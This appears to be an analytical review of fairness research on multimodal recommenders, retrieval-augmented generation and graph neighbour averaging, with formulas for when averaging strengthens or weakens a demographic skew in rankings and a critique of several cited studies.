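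- **MicroLens** has 123,368 interactions between 5,936 users and 12,414 short videos. The features come from video frames, titles and sound, and the only sensitive attribute is gender.

The image encoder was ResNet50, an older image-recognition network, and separate encoders processed the text and sound. None of them was CLIP, so the study shows what can happen with frozen features in general but can't measure what CLIP's associations contribute.

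In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues averaged the frozen features of items a user had interacted with and trained a classifier to predict the user's attributes from the average. Prediction became more accurate when they included more content, and when they combined images, text and sound instead of using only one. They conclude that richer content leaks more sensitive information.

This is unsurprising, since a longer list of the films someone has watched gives more information about that person, however the system encodes the films. The titles alone might reveal as much, but the test doesn't include that comparison.

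The team then trained complete recommenders and probed two vectors for each user, the one the recommender had learned for that user and the average of those it had learned for the user's items. They trained the classifier on 80% of the users and tested it on the other 20%. The table gives the AUC for gender, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen woman and man in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

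| Recommender | MovieLens, user vector | MovieLens, average of items | MicroLens, user vector | MicroLens, average of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| MMGCN | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| LATTICE | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| FREEDOM | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| DRAGON | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| FMMRec (corrected) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The first five are published recommenders that use item features, and the classifier could predict gender fairly well from the user vectors that each of them learned. On MovieLens, it also picked the right age group out of seven for about half of the users, compared with about 35% for always guessing the largest group.

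All five recommenders use item features, so the table can't show whether the pictures and text made the leak worse. Clicks alone can reveal gender if women and men tend to watch different films. Chen and colleagues write that multimodal recommenders "may inherit additional sensitive information" from the features. Testing this would require training the same recommender with and without the features and probing both versions.

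### What FMMRec changes

The last row of the table is Chen and colleagues' own method, FMMRec, which leaves the encoders untouched and works on their output:

1. For each type of feature, one network produces a filtered version of every item's vector, and another produces a biased version. Classifiers try to predict users' attributes from both. Training makes this as hard as possible for the filtered version and as easy as possible for the biased one, while keeping the filtered version close to the original.
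2. The system finds each user's nearest neighbours twice, once with the filtered features and once with the biased ones. It then adds the filtered neighbours' vectors to the user's vector and subtracts the biased neighbours' vectors, both with a small weight.
3. A final set of filters removes more of the sensitive information from the user and item vectors, again by training against classifiers that try to recover it.

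This brought the AUC for gender close to 0.5 but reduced accuracy somewhat. On MovieLens, recall in the top 20 was 0.221, compared with 0.248 for LATTICE, the recommender that FMMRec builds on. On MicroLens it was 0.075, compared with 0.086 for DRAGON. The balance can be adjusted by changing the weight of the penalty on user vectors. When Chen and colleagues raised this weight from 0.01 to 1, the AUC for gender on MovieLens fell from 0.73 to 0.50, and recall fell from 0.238 to 0.190.

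At the strongest setting of another penalty, the score for predicting age from a user's items fell from 0.35 to 0.05. A classifier with no information about age could still be right about 35% of the time by always guessing the largest age group. A score of 0.05 therefore suggests that something went wrong with the classifier, and it can't show that the information has gone.

### Leakage about users is different from unequal exposure

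Chen and colleagues aim for counterfactual fairness, which means that a user's recommendations would stay the same if only their gender, age or occupation were different. This concerns how the system treats its users and, in part, their privacy, whereas the skew in image search concerns the people in the pictures. A shop could hide every customer's gender and still show them all the same page of photographs with eight men and two women, or it could know every customer's gender and show everyone equal numbers of men and women.

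The makers of items are a third group with an interest in the ranking. Chen and colleagues leave unfairness towards items to future work, but *Generating with Fairness* (2025) studies one form of it, which it calls visibility bias. Recommenders that rely on pictures and text can put items at a disadvantage when some of that content is missing. The paper therefore treats recommenders that ignore content as its standard of fairness, although they are less accurate. The groups it compares are complete and incomplete items, not demographic groups. If small sellers upload fewer photographs than large ones, visibility bias could still disadvantage them, but that would require data about the sellers. (Popularity can have a similar effect without any missing content.)

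None of these studies counts the people shown in the recommended pictures. An operator who has trained a recommender on CLIP vectors therefore can't use a leakage score to determine whether the results are still skewed.

### When a language model writes from the results

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes an answer using the results of a search, so a skewed search can affect the answer as well as the list of results. The most direct evidence comes from text search and doesn't involve CLIP or images.

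Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked questions that either a woman or a man could correctly answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" They scored each retrieved document and each answer as +1 if it was about a woman, −1 if it was about a man and 0 otherwise, and averaged the scores over all questions. They then fine-tuned the text encoder to different degrees, to create versions ranging from a strong preference for men to a strong preference for women, and connected 20 of these to six language models. The results fit a straight line:

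R = s·E + L + ε

R is the bias of the answers, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the bias of the language model without retrieval. The slope s measures how sensitive the answers are to the documents, and ε covers other influences, such as irrelevant documents.

All six models were highly sensitive to gender bias in the retrieved documents. With the original encoder, Llama 8B's answers scored −0.62 when the documents scored −0.25, and its answers were balanced when the documents scored 0.38. The slope between these points is about 1, so a change in the documents produced a roughly equal change in the answers. Because the language model favoured men by itself, the search had to favour women for the answers to be balanced.

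This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between existing models, because Kim and colleagues changed the encoder's bias and observed the answers. It is also compatible with the findings of Ramos and colleagues, whose systems describe a picture they are given, whereas in retrieval-augmented generation the encoder determines which items the language model receives. A trained connector cannot recover an item that the search left out.

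*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) measured gender bias in the collection and in the search results separately. The collection held biographies of historical figures, and each question offered one woman and one man from the same occupation, such as the philosophers Susanne Langer and Plato. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the collection scored −0.491, which corresponds to about 75% men, and the top search results scored −0.8, or 90% men. A Llama model was nearly balanced without retrieval (−0.073), but scored −0.8 with one retrieved document and −0.664 with five.

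The prompt partly explains this large effect, because it told the model to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" and both answers were acceptable. A model that followed a document about Plato was therefore following instructions. The effect would probably be smaller for questions with only one right answer. Retrieval also weakened a safeguard. Gemma, a model from Google, refused 96.8% of the gender questions without documents but only 14.5% with one.

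Retrieval can also reduce bias. On political questions, the same Llama model leaned strongly left without documents (−0.72), and adding one document from a balanced collection reduced this lean to −0.30. The effect thus depends on whether the search results or the language model is more skewed.

Stereotyped documents may also affect answers about groups they don't mention. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) tested models with and without a collection of stereotypical texts, including on types of bias the texts didn't cover. For ambiguous questions about nationality, GPT-3.5's bias score rose from 17.75 to 24.09 with the texts. A Qwen model's score rose from 10.79 to 23.54 for questions about physical appearance, but stayed at 5.21 for sexual orientation.

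### Does retrieved text override what a picture shows?

In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) test models that receive a picture and a text together, which is closer to image retrieval. One test uses FACET, a set of photographs labelled with each person's profession and perceived gender. The model was asked to write a short story about the pictured person's working day, using "he" or "she". Jung and Wang compared the pronouns with the gender labels, first when the model received no extra text and then when it received the gender-neutral introduction of the Wikipedia article on the profession.

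Adding the text hardly changed overall accuracy, which fell from 84.91% to 84.34% for Qwen2.5-VL and rose from 90.24% to 90.89% for DeepSeek-VL. With Qwen2.5-VL, 5.41% of the right answers became wrong and 26.62% of the wrong answers became right, which is about 4.6 new errors and 4.0 corrections per 100 stories. With DeepSeek-VL, corrections slightly outnumbered new errors.

Jung and Wang attribute the new errors to occupational stereotypes that override the visible evidence. This may be right, but they don't report the errors separately for women and men. If stereotypes were the cause, the model should mostly switch to "he" for women in male-dominated professions and to "she" for men in female-dominated ones. The published totals can't distinguish this pattern from random switching. A comparison with an irrelevant text of the same length would also help, because any change to a prompt can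 alter some answers.

Their explanation of the mechanism also can't show why a particular answer changed. They found that adding text reduces the share of the model's attention that goes to the picture and makes the remaining attention less focused, but the pattern was the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

The paper also introduces BAIR, a correction that restores the model's attention to the picture without retraining. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with text to 88.56%, higher than its accuracy without text. The share of right answers that became wrong when text was added fell only from 5.41% to 4.64%, while the share of wrong answers that became right rose from 26.62% to 50.31%. BAIR therefore helped mainly by correcting mistakes the model made from the picture alone. It made almost no difference on DeepSeek-VL.

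## When does averaging over linked items strengthen a skew, and when does it weaken it?

Neighbour averaging can enlarge or shrink the part of a vector that carries gender, as a trained layer can, but without any training. Graph researchers mostly worry about enlargement. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual account, in which repeated averaging can tie nodes' vectors more and more closely to their group if the nodes mostly link to others in that group. This happens in some graphs, but in others averaging weakens the difference between groups or even reverses it.

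### How averaging changes the gap

For a neutral query such as "a doctor giving a lecture", suppose pictures of men have a mean similarity of μ_M and pictures of women a mean of μ_W, with the same standard deviation σ in both groups. The standardised gap is then (μ_M − μ_W) / σ. Averaging replaces each picture's score with the mean score of its d neighbours, a share h of which show someone of the same gender.

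1. The men's new mean is hμ_M + (1 − h)μ_W, and the women's is hμ_W + (1 − h)μ_M. The difference between them is (2h − 1)(μ_M − μ_W), so averaging shrinks the gap between the means by the factor 2h − 1.
2. Scores also vary within each group, for example because only some of the pictures show a lecture hall. If this variation is independent from one neighbour to the next, the mean of d scores has a standard deviation of only σ / √d.
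3. Dividing the new gap by the new spread gives

new standardised gap = (2h − 1)√d × old standardised gap

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a smaller gap between the means doesn't improve it if the spread shrinks even more.

If each picture has ten neighbours and h = 0.8, averaging shrinks the gap between the means to 60% of its original size and the spread to 32%, so the standardised gap nearly doubles. A starting gap of 0.2 becomes 0.38. Small gaps have a larger effect at the top of a list, so in a collection that is half men and half women, men's share of the top 1% rises from about 63% to 74%. With h = 0.6, the standardised gap instead falls from 0.2 to 0.13, and men's share of the top 1% falls to about 58%.

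The break-even for ten neighbours is h = 0.66. In general it is

h = 1/2 + 1 / (2√d)

This gives 0.75 for four neighbours and 0.55 for a hundred. In a densely linked collection, even a mild preference for same-group links would strengthen the skew, if the variation within groups is independent.

The gap disappears at h = 0.5 and reverses below that. At h = 0.2, men's and women's pictures each take most of their score from the other group, so a gap of 0.2 in men's favour becomes 0.38 in women's favour, and men's share of the top 1% falls to about 26%. Purchase links could have this effect in a shop where couples buy matching clothes. With ten neighbours, the gap shrinks only if h is between 0.34 and 0.66, so an operator who adds too many cross-group links to correct a skew can create one in favour of the other group.

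### Why the spread matters differently for classifiers

Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, also separate the difference between group means from the spread within groups, but they study predictions rather than rankings. For a classifier, they prove that

difference in average predictions ≤ L(‖W‖δ + 2S)

Here δ is the largest distance between the groups' mean vectors, S is the largest spread within a group after the final layer W, and L is a constant that depends on the output function. The bound allows more unfairness as the spread grows, but in a ranking, a larger spread makes a given gap matter less.

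The two results are compatible. The classifier's bound limits the worst-case difference, while the skew of a ranking depends on the ratio of gap to spread. If averaging halved both the gap and the spread, the bound would halve, but every search would return the same list. So a proof that averaging or a correction makes a classifier fairer doesn't establish that it makes search fairer.

### Keeping the item's own score, and averaging twice

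Most systems keep an item's own vector. The standard formula for neighbour averaging includes it with the neighbours' vectors, and the design that Kariotakis and Konar start from mixes the original vectors back in at every round. The table shows how such choices change the example, with ten neighbours and a starting gap of 0.2.

| How the system averages | Change in gap, h = 0.6 | Men in top 1% | Change in gap, h = 0.8 | Men in top 1% |
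|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | × 1 | 63% | × 1 | 63% |
| Neighbours only | × 0.63 | 58% | × 1.90 | 74% |
| Neighbours and the item, equal weights | × 0.90 | 62% | × 2.11 | 76% |
| Half the item, half its neighbours | × 1.14 | 65% | × 1.53 | 69% |
| Neighbours only, two rounds | × 0.29 | 54% | × 2.61 | 81% |
| Neighbours only, correlated at 0.3 | × 0.33 | 54% | × 0.99 | 63% |

Giving the item's own score half the weight makes the effect of averaging milder at h = 0.8, but at h = 0.6 the skew now grows instead of shrinking. The item's own score preserves half of the original gap, while averaging in the neighbours' scores cancels some of the random variation. The break-even falls to about h = 0.52, so if the variation is independent, even a slight excess of same-group links would strengthen the skew.

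The row for two rounds assumes that an item's neighbours have few other neighbours in common. At h = 0.6 and h = 0.8, the second round changes the gap in the same direction as the first. Between those values, it can partly undo the first round's effect. At h = 0.7, for example, one round multiplies the gap by 1.26, but two rounds multiply it by only 1.16. Below h = 0.5, the first round reverses the direction of the gap and the second restores it, because (2h − 1)² is positive.

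*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) explains this behaviour using the graph's eigenvectors, which are patterns of scores across the items. Any set of scores is a weighted sum of these patterns, and averaging shrinks each one at its own rate. Patterns that differ little between linked items shrink slowly. If men's and women's pictures form two clusters with few links between them, the difference between the clusters is one of the slowest patterns to shrink and remains after most other variation has gone. If the links mainly follow product category instead, the differences between categories outlast those between men and women.

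### When linked items resemble one another

The last row of the table drops the least realistic assumption, which is that neighbours vary independently. Suppose that the scores of an item's neighbours, after subtracting their group means, have a correlation of ρ with one another. The standard deviation of their average is then

σ × √( (1 + (d − 1)ρ) / d )

With ten neighbours and ρ = 0.3, averaging reduces the spread to 61% of its original size, instead of 32% at ρ = 0. At h = 0.8, the gap between the means shrinks to 60%, so the standardised gap hardly changes. The break-even value of h rises from 0.66 to 0.80. Adding more neighbours makes little difference, because averaging can't multiply the standardised gap by more than (2h − 1) / √ρ, which is 1.10 here.

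Linked items' scores are likely to be somewhat correlated in any graph that helps with search. Scores within a group vary partly with relevance, such as whether a picture shows a lecture. If an item's neighbours were no more relevant to the query than random pictures, averaging over them would replace useful information with noise. A useful graph links items with similar content, which tend to have similar scores. The simple formula therefore probably overstates how much such a graph strengthens the skew.

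The formula is exact when the system ranks averaged vectors by their dot product with the query. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the averaged vector, and dissimilar vectors have a shorter average than similar ones. If the stored vectors have length 1, an average score of 0.20 becomes 0.25 when the averaged vector has length 0.8, and 0.22 when it has length 0.9. This favours a group whose pictures have more varied neighbours, whatever the value of h.

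### Why the same-group share can mislead

So far both groups have had the same size and the same h. If men's pictures have a same-group link share of h_M and women's pictures a share of h_W, averaging multiplies the gap between the means by

h_M + h_W − 1

Suppose men appear in 90% of a collection's pictures and the links ignore gender. Then h_M is 0.9 and h_W is 0.1, so the gap between the means disappears. But 82% of all links join pictures of the same gender, because most of the pictures show men. An operator who saw only the 82% might wrongly conclude that the graph strengthens the skew.

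The assortativity coefficient, a standard measure of how strongly links favour the same group, corrects for group size. If every item has the same number of links, it equals h_M + h_W − 1, which makes it a better guide than the raw share.

In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) studied systems that recommend new links, such as friends or co-authors. They generated graphs modelled on three real networks: political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific collaborations. For each type, they combined 32 settings for group size with 32 for the preference for same-group links, and had the systems recommend ten new links per node. Fairness depended strongly on the structure of the graph. When the preference for same-group links was held constant, even methods designed for fairness remained sensitive to other structural differences, such as how central each group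 is and how easily information reaches it. These results are about social networks, but a collection graph could have the same kinds of imbalance.

### A published condition for amplification

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, derived a condition much like the one above. They set out to correct the common belief that averaging always makes vectors more biased, and showed that it does so if the preference for same-group links is strong enough. Their model is a random graph in which the probability of a link depends on whether two nodes belong to the same group. Each group's vectors follow a normal distribution, with different means but the same spread. One round of averaging increases bias if

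(ν₁ − ν₂)² × min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1

Averaging shrinks the distance between the group means to ν₁ − ν₂ times its original size. ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the expected numbers of vectors in the average for a node of each group, including the node's own. If the node's own vector is left out, taking the square root of this condition gives the rule that (2h − 1)√d must exceed 1. For two equal groups and ten links per node, ν₁ − ν₂ is (1 + 10(2h − 1)) / 11, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are both 11. The break-even point is then about h = 0.62, compared with 0.66 when only the neighbours are averaged.

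Jiang and colleagues measure bias by an upper limit on how much information a node's vector contains about its group, not by who appears in a ranking. But in their model, averaging changes the standardised gap by the same factor in every direction of the embedding space, so when the groups are the same size, the condition also applies to the scores for any single query. When the groups differ in size, meeting the condition still guarantees that bias increases, but bias can also increase when the condition isn't met.

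The condition squares the difference, so it can hold whether averaging strengthens the gap or reverses it. With equal groups and ten links, it holds for a reversed gap when h is below 0.28. This makes sense for a measure of what vectors reveal, since a large gap identifies the groups whichever one it favours. An operator who wants to know which group gains from averaging also needs the sign of the difference.

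Jiang and colleagues also conclude that bias grows with the number of nodes. This is true only because they hold density, the fraction of possible pairs that are linked, constant. At a density of 0.001, a graph of 10,000 nodes has about ten links per node and a graph of 100,000 has about a hundred. A shop's catalogue can grow tenfold without each product gaining links, and the condition then predicts almost no change in bias.

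### Does the condition fit real social networks?

Jiang and colleagues compared classifiers with and without neighbour averaging on three social networks. Pokec-z and Pokec-n are samples of users from the Slovak social network Pokec, and the classifiers predicted each user's field of work. The third dataset covers about 400 NBA players, with links from Twitter, and the classifiers predicted whether each player earned more than the median salary. The groups were defined by region for Pokec users and by nationality, American or foreign, for NBA players.

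The table compares a plain classifier with the simplified network of Wu and colleagues, the tested network closest to pure averaging. The parity gap is the difference in percentage points between the groups' rates of positive predictions, shown with its standard deviation over five runs.

| Network | Same-group links | Parity gap without averaging | Parity gap with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 95% | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 4.8 ± 0.3 |
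| Pokec-n | 95% | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 2.2 ± 0.3 |
| NBA | 72% | 22.4 ± 1.9 | 22.6 ± 3.9 |

Averaging clearly increased the gap on Pokec-z. On Pokec-n the increase was no larger than the variation between runs, although the same-group share was almost identical to Pokec-z's. The gap did not change on the NBA data, but three of the four networks with averaging were fairer there than the plain classifier when measured by equal opportunity, which compares the groups' rates of positive predictions only among players who earned more than the median.

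The NBA result doesn't fit the simple formula. A smaller version of the dataset, used in later work, averages 93 links per player. With that many links, two equal groups and independent variation, a same-group share of 72% would multiply the standardised gap by more than four. Unequal group sizes could explain part of the mismatch with the formula, because random links would then also produce a high same-group share. Players who follow one another may also have similar profiles, so averaging would reduce the spread much less. These classifiers also learned to predict salary, so their outputs depend on more than the averaging.

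### The same network with and without averaging

In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) looked at the vectors inside such networks, also using Pokec-z. Their sample has 5,631 users with an average of 6.4 links each, and the sensitive attribute is again the user's region.

1. They trained two networks to predict users' fields of work from profile data that left out the region. Both had two layers of the same size, but only one averaged over neighbours.
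2. They froze the first layer of each network and used its output as the users' embeddings.
3. They trained a probe on each set of embeddings to predict the user's region.

Without averaging, the probe assigned every user to the larger region, even users whose neighbours all came from the smaller one. With averaging, it was much more accurate for users whose neighbours mostly came from the smaller region. Lin and colleagues conclude that averaging collects sensitive information from a user's neighbours and so amplifies bias.

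The direction is consistent with the formula. If 95% of links stay within a region, as Jiang and colleagues found for Pokec-z, then averaging over 6.4 links would more than double a standardised gap between groups of equal size. That could make a weak signal strong enough for the probe to use.

The experiment is less informative about the size of the effect. When one group is larger, a probe that minimises its errors will choose that group whenever the evidence is weak, so the embeddings without averaging may still have contained some information about region. The AUC would have shown whether they did. The two networks also learned different weights. Taking the embeddings from the network without averaging, averaging them over linked items, and rerunning the probe would have isolated the effect and better matched the use of a frozen encoder.

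Averaging can also help a probe in a way that it can't help a search query. Averaging over many of the same people gives friends similar vectors. A probe trained on the regions of some of these friends may therefore predict the regions of the others, even if nothing in their profiles is related to region. A text query has no such training, so a more accurate probe doesn't imply an equally large increase in skew.

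### What the BeMap theorem proves

Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They split each vector into a fair part and a "bias residual", and define bias as

bias = 1 / (mean squared distance between a node's bias residual and the centre of its group)

Bias by this definition increases when nodes gather more closely around their group's centre. According to the theorem, one round of averaging multiplies the mean squared distance to that centre by the average of 1/d, where d is a node's number of links. If every node has ten links, the mean squared distance falls to a tenth and the bias rises tenfold.

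This is the √d half of the formula above, since a tenth of the squared distance corresponds to a spread smaller by a factor of √10. The measure omits the other half because it ignores the distance between the groups' centres. Lin and colleagues argue that averaging leaves each group's centre in place, but their proof shows this only for the centre of all the nodes together.

This is a serious problem because the theorem applies to random graphs in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, whatever their groups. Averaging in such a graph moves the groups' means closer together. With two equal groups, and each node's vector averaged with those of ten linked nodes, the gap between the means falls to about an eleventh of its original size and the standardised gap to 30%. Averaging therefore makes the groups harder to tell apart in the same graphs for which the theorem gives a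 large increase in bias.

Their account of when averaging is harmless is better supported. They show that if every node's neighbourhood, including the node itself, contains the groups in the same proportions, all the averages have the same centre. The gap between the group means is then multiplied by zero. Their correction uses this idea by balancing each node's neighbours. The experiment and the formula support their broader claim that unbalanced neighbourhoods can amplify bias, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

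### Do the features or the links matter more?

Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, created synthetic graphs with two sensitive attributes, one major and one minor, and made biased and debiased versions of both the features and the links. For the major attribute, 80% of the biased links joined nodes in the same group, compared with 65% of the debiased links. For the minor attribute, the shares were 67% and 57%. They trained a two-layer graph network on each combination of features and links and averaged the results over ten runs.

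Their main measure is distance correlation, which ranges from 0, if the predictions are independent of both attributes, to 1. The table gives it as a percentage, along with the parity gap for each attribute in percentage points.

| Features | Links | Distance correlation | Parity gap, major attribute | Parity gap, minor attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased | Debiased | 12.6 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
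| Debiased | Biased | 17.0 | 35.9 | 11.9 |
| Biased | Debiased | 26.8 | 15.4 | 29.2 |
| Biased | Biased | 27.5 | 35.8 | 11.6 |

Compared with clean data, biased features raised the distance correlation by 14.2 points and biased links raised it by 4.4. (The paper's table gives 4.41 for the links, but its text gives 4.14.) Song and Palanisamy conclude that most of the bias comes from the features, while links and averaging play a complementary role.

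The parity gaps show that this conclusion depends on the measure. For the major attribute, biased links added about 25 points to the gap and biased features only five. For the minor attribute, with biased features, replacing debiased links with biased ones cut the gap from 29.2 to 11.6. An operator who checks only gender could therefore miss an opposite change for age.

Song and Palanisamy also tested how well an attacker who knew the attributes of a few nodes could infer those of the others. The attack worked best when both the features and the links were biased. When the features were debiased, the choice of links made little difference. The formula predicts a similar pattern for rankings, because averaging multiplies the gap already in the features, so a gap of zero stays at zero.

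None of these runs left out the graph, so they can't show how much bias averaging adds. Song and Palanisamy take the inequality that remained in the cleanest case as some support for the view that averaging amplifies hidden bias. But the "debiased" features and links still contained some bias, and the network may also have learned bias from the labels. A network trained on the same features without links would have helped separate these explanations.

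### Graphs built from the encoder's own similarities

Purchase links contain information that the encoder doesn't have. Other graphs use only the encoder's vectors, linking each picture to those with the most similar ones. The earlier Flickr30K graph works this way, and so do many methods for re-ranking search results, which run an ordinary search and then use the similarities among the images to improve the order. *Understanding Image Retrieval Re-Ranking* (2020) recasts this process as a graph neural network, so a search engine can be averaging over neighbours even if its operator has never built a graph.

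Some systems combine both kinds of link. *TEAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing graph but selects neighbouring texts and images partly by embedding similarity, then adds similar items from elsewhere in the collection. The encoder would therefore influence which products affect one another even in a shop with real purchase data.

If an encoder places pictures of men close together, a similarity graph will contain many links between them, and averaging will mix vectors that already share the same bias. This doesn't always strengthen the skew, because the pictures also resemble one another in content. Suppose the scores of an item's ten neighbours have a correlation of 0.8 after subtracting the group means. Averaging then strengthens the skew only if h, the share of neighbours showing the same gender as the item, is above 0.95. Among close-up portraits, h might be that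 high, and averaging could strengthen the skew. Among photographs of whole scenes, the setting may matter more than the person, so h could be much lower and averaging would weaken the skew.

The shared source also complicates corrections. If an operator removes gender from the stored vectors but keeps links calculated from the old ones, those links could enlarge the small gap that most corrections leave. Averaging can even create a gap where none remains, because the formula that rules this out assumes that neighbours are typical members of their group, while similarity links select particular ones. For example, a new gap can appear for "a chief executive" if pictures of men link mainly to women in suits and pictures of women link mainly to men in casual clothes. Rebuilding the links from the corrected vectors would at least keep the old gender associations from determining the neighbours.

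Two standard fairness datasets in the graph literature have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues explain that links in Credit connect customers with similar credit accounts, while links in Recidivism connect defendants with similar demographic information and criminal records. Race is the sensitive attribute in Recidivism, so linking defendants this way may itself have produced same-race links. Results on these graphs may apply to similarity graphs, but they provide little evidence about links that arise from what people buy or whom they know.

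### Nobody seems to have tested this in image search

No published study seems to compare who appears in image search results with and without neighbour averaging, so the evidence that links change the skew is indirect. It comes from a calculation and from experiments on social networks and synthetic graphs. Most of those experiments measure classifiers' predictions.

Studies of image retrieval such as *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* count the groups in the results, but rank the images directly by their similarity to the query. Studies of graph-based recommenders include the links but examine users. *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* (2021) found that information from each successive step out in a user's graph neighbourhood helped predict the user's gender, age or occupation. Chen and colleagues also measured what a recommender's vectors reveal about its users. Neither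 result shows whether the recommended pictures contain more men than women.

A direct test would take little compute because it needs no training. An operator could run the same neutral queries on the frozen vectors and on their averages, and count the people in both sets of results. A third run would give each item the same number of links but choose its neighbours at random. Comparing the two averaged runs would separate the effect of which items are linked from the effect of averaging itself. The main obstacle is that an operator with real purchase links would first have to label the people in the shop's photographs.

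## How do well-connected items and popularity shape who is recommended?

Neighbour averaging changes an item's rank through the content of its neighbours, but a graph can also raise an item because of its position in the graph. If two photographs match a query equally well, a system that gives weight to links will put the one with more links first, whatever its neighbours show. The evidence on this comes from the graph literature, mostly from work on social networks and recommenders trained on clicks.

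### When does a bonus for links favour one group?

Suppose a photo library ranks pictures by

score = similarity to the query + λ × link bonus

Half the pictures show men and half show women, and the similarity scores of both groups have the same mean and spread. Half of all the pictures are well linked, and their bonus raises their scores by one standard deviation of similarity relative to the rest. The well-linked half then makes up 95% of the top 1%, by the bell-curve calculation used earlier.

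The top places can be divided very unequally among pictures and still be divided equally between men and women. This is the case if the two groups have equal numbers of pictures, half of each group's pictures are well linked, and well-linked pictures fill 95% of the top places. If instead 70% of the men's pictures and 30% of the women's are well linked, men fill 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68% of the top places. If those figures are swapped, women fill 68%.

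The bonus moves the results towards the mix of people in the well-linked pictures, so in this example it can't raise the men's share above 70%. The skew appears as long as men's pictures have more links, even if the encoder and the collection are neutral and the choice of neighbours ignores gender, so that the assortativity coefficient is zero. An operator who checks only which groups link to each other would miss the skew.

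### The link term in TEAM

TEAM, the system for multimodal graphs by Li and colleagues, contains a bonus of this kind. For a target item r, it scores the text or picture of each nearby item u by

score = λₛ × similarity + λₕ / (steps from r to u) + λ_d × (normalised log of u's number of links)

The three λs are non-negative weights. Similarity is the main term, and the other two favour items that are close in the graph and items with many links. The logarithm limits the advantage of the largest hubs, since going from 10 links to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

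This rule chooses the 16 nearby texts and pictures that TEAM uses as context when it computes the vector of item r, but it doesn't rank search results. A hub with a high score therefore influences the vectors of many other items but may not appear in many result lists. If most hubs showed men, the vectors of all items might shift in a similar direction, and a shared shift would hardly change their order. The effect on a ranking is hard to predict without a test.

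Li and colleagues warn that TEAM's "semantic supplementation may amplify frequent entities, hubs, or spurious correlations", and advise operators to audit relevant groups. This warning concerns a different step, the search for similar items elsewhere in the collection, which has no link term. The search can still favour another kind of hub: vectors that lie close to many others and so turn up in many searches. Li and colleagues tested TEAM on classification, link prediction, and text and image generation, but did not measure demographic effects.

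A system can favour well-connected items even without an explicit bonus for links. In the standard formula for neighbour averaging, the weights add up to more than one for an item with more links than its neighbours. Suppose a picture has 39 links and its neighbours have nine each. Its own vector gets a weight of 1/40, and its neighbours' vectors get a total weight of 39/√(40 × 10), or 1.95. If every picture starts with a similarity of 0.20 to the query, this one ends up with a dot product of 0.395, while a picture with nine links whose neighbours also have nine stays at 0.20. Operators who average frozen vectors and then rank by dot product would therefore be ranking largely by number of links. Cosine similarity removes most of this advantage because it divides by the length of the vector.

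### Does graph convolution amplify popularity?

Recommenders trained on clicks do usually rank by dot product, and in their graphs an item's number of links is simply its number of clicks. A widely used example is LightGCN, which starts from a trainable vector for each user and item and ignores pictures and text. In each round, or layer, it updates the vectors of a user u and an item i by

eᵤ ← Σᵢ eᵢ / √(dᵤdᵢ), over the items that u clicked

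eᵢ ← Σᵤ eᵤ / √(dᵢdᵤ), over the users who clicked i

Here dᵤ and dᵢ are the numbers of clicks. The final vector is the average over all layers, including the starting one, and the score is eᵤ · eᵢ.

In *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained LightGCN with different numbers of graph convolution layers on Gowalla, a dataset of places that users visited. With more layers, recall in the top 20 recommendations rose, but the share of "tail" items (the least popular 80%) among them fell significantly.

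They explain this by how strongly an item pulls on users' vectors during training. They show that the expected pull of an item with d clicks is proportional to d^(3/2). Each click adds a term to the training objective, which gives a factor of d. The update also sums over d links, each scaled by 1/√d, which gives another factor of √d. An item with four times as many clicks therefore pulls eight times as hard, all else being equal. This moves users' vectors towards popular items and raises those items' scores.

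Chen and colleagues also argue that the gap in scores between a popular and an unpopular item widens with each layer, but one step is weak. It requires the popular item to give a user's vector at least as much weight as the unpopular item does. For a user who clicked both, LightGCN's formula gives the popular item less weight, because dᵢ is in the denominator. The team supports the step with averages measured on their data, where the weight generally rose with popularity, but this does not prove that the step holds in general.

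Better evidence comes from changing the trained model. Chen and colleagues estimated the popularity effect after each layer and subtracted part of it. On Gowalla, recall for unpopular (tail) items rose from 0.043 to 0.054, and overall recall rose slightly, from 0.182 to 0.183. At least some of the disadvantage to unpopular items therefore wasn't needed for accuracy.

### How much of the amplification is due to the graph?

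Recommenders without a graph also amplify popularity. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each user and item directly from clicks. In a dataset from the Chinese review site Douban, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions but filled over 99.7% of the recommendation slots. The top 0.6% alone filled more than 63%.

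Lin and colleagues arranged predicted scores in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and decomposed it into a sum of simple patterns. In matrix factorisation, LightGCN and another graph model, the strongest pattern was almost identical to the items' popularity, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. Short user and item vectors can represent only a few patterns, and the model learns the strongest one first, so popularity counts for more in the predictions than it did in the data. When they shortened the vectors, the share of popular items rose.

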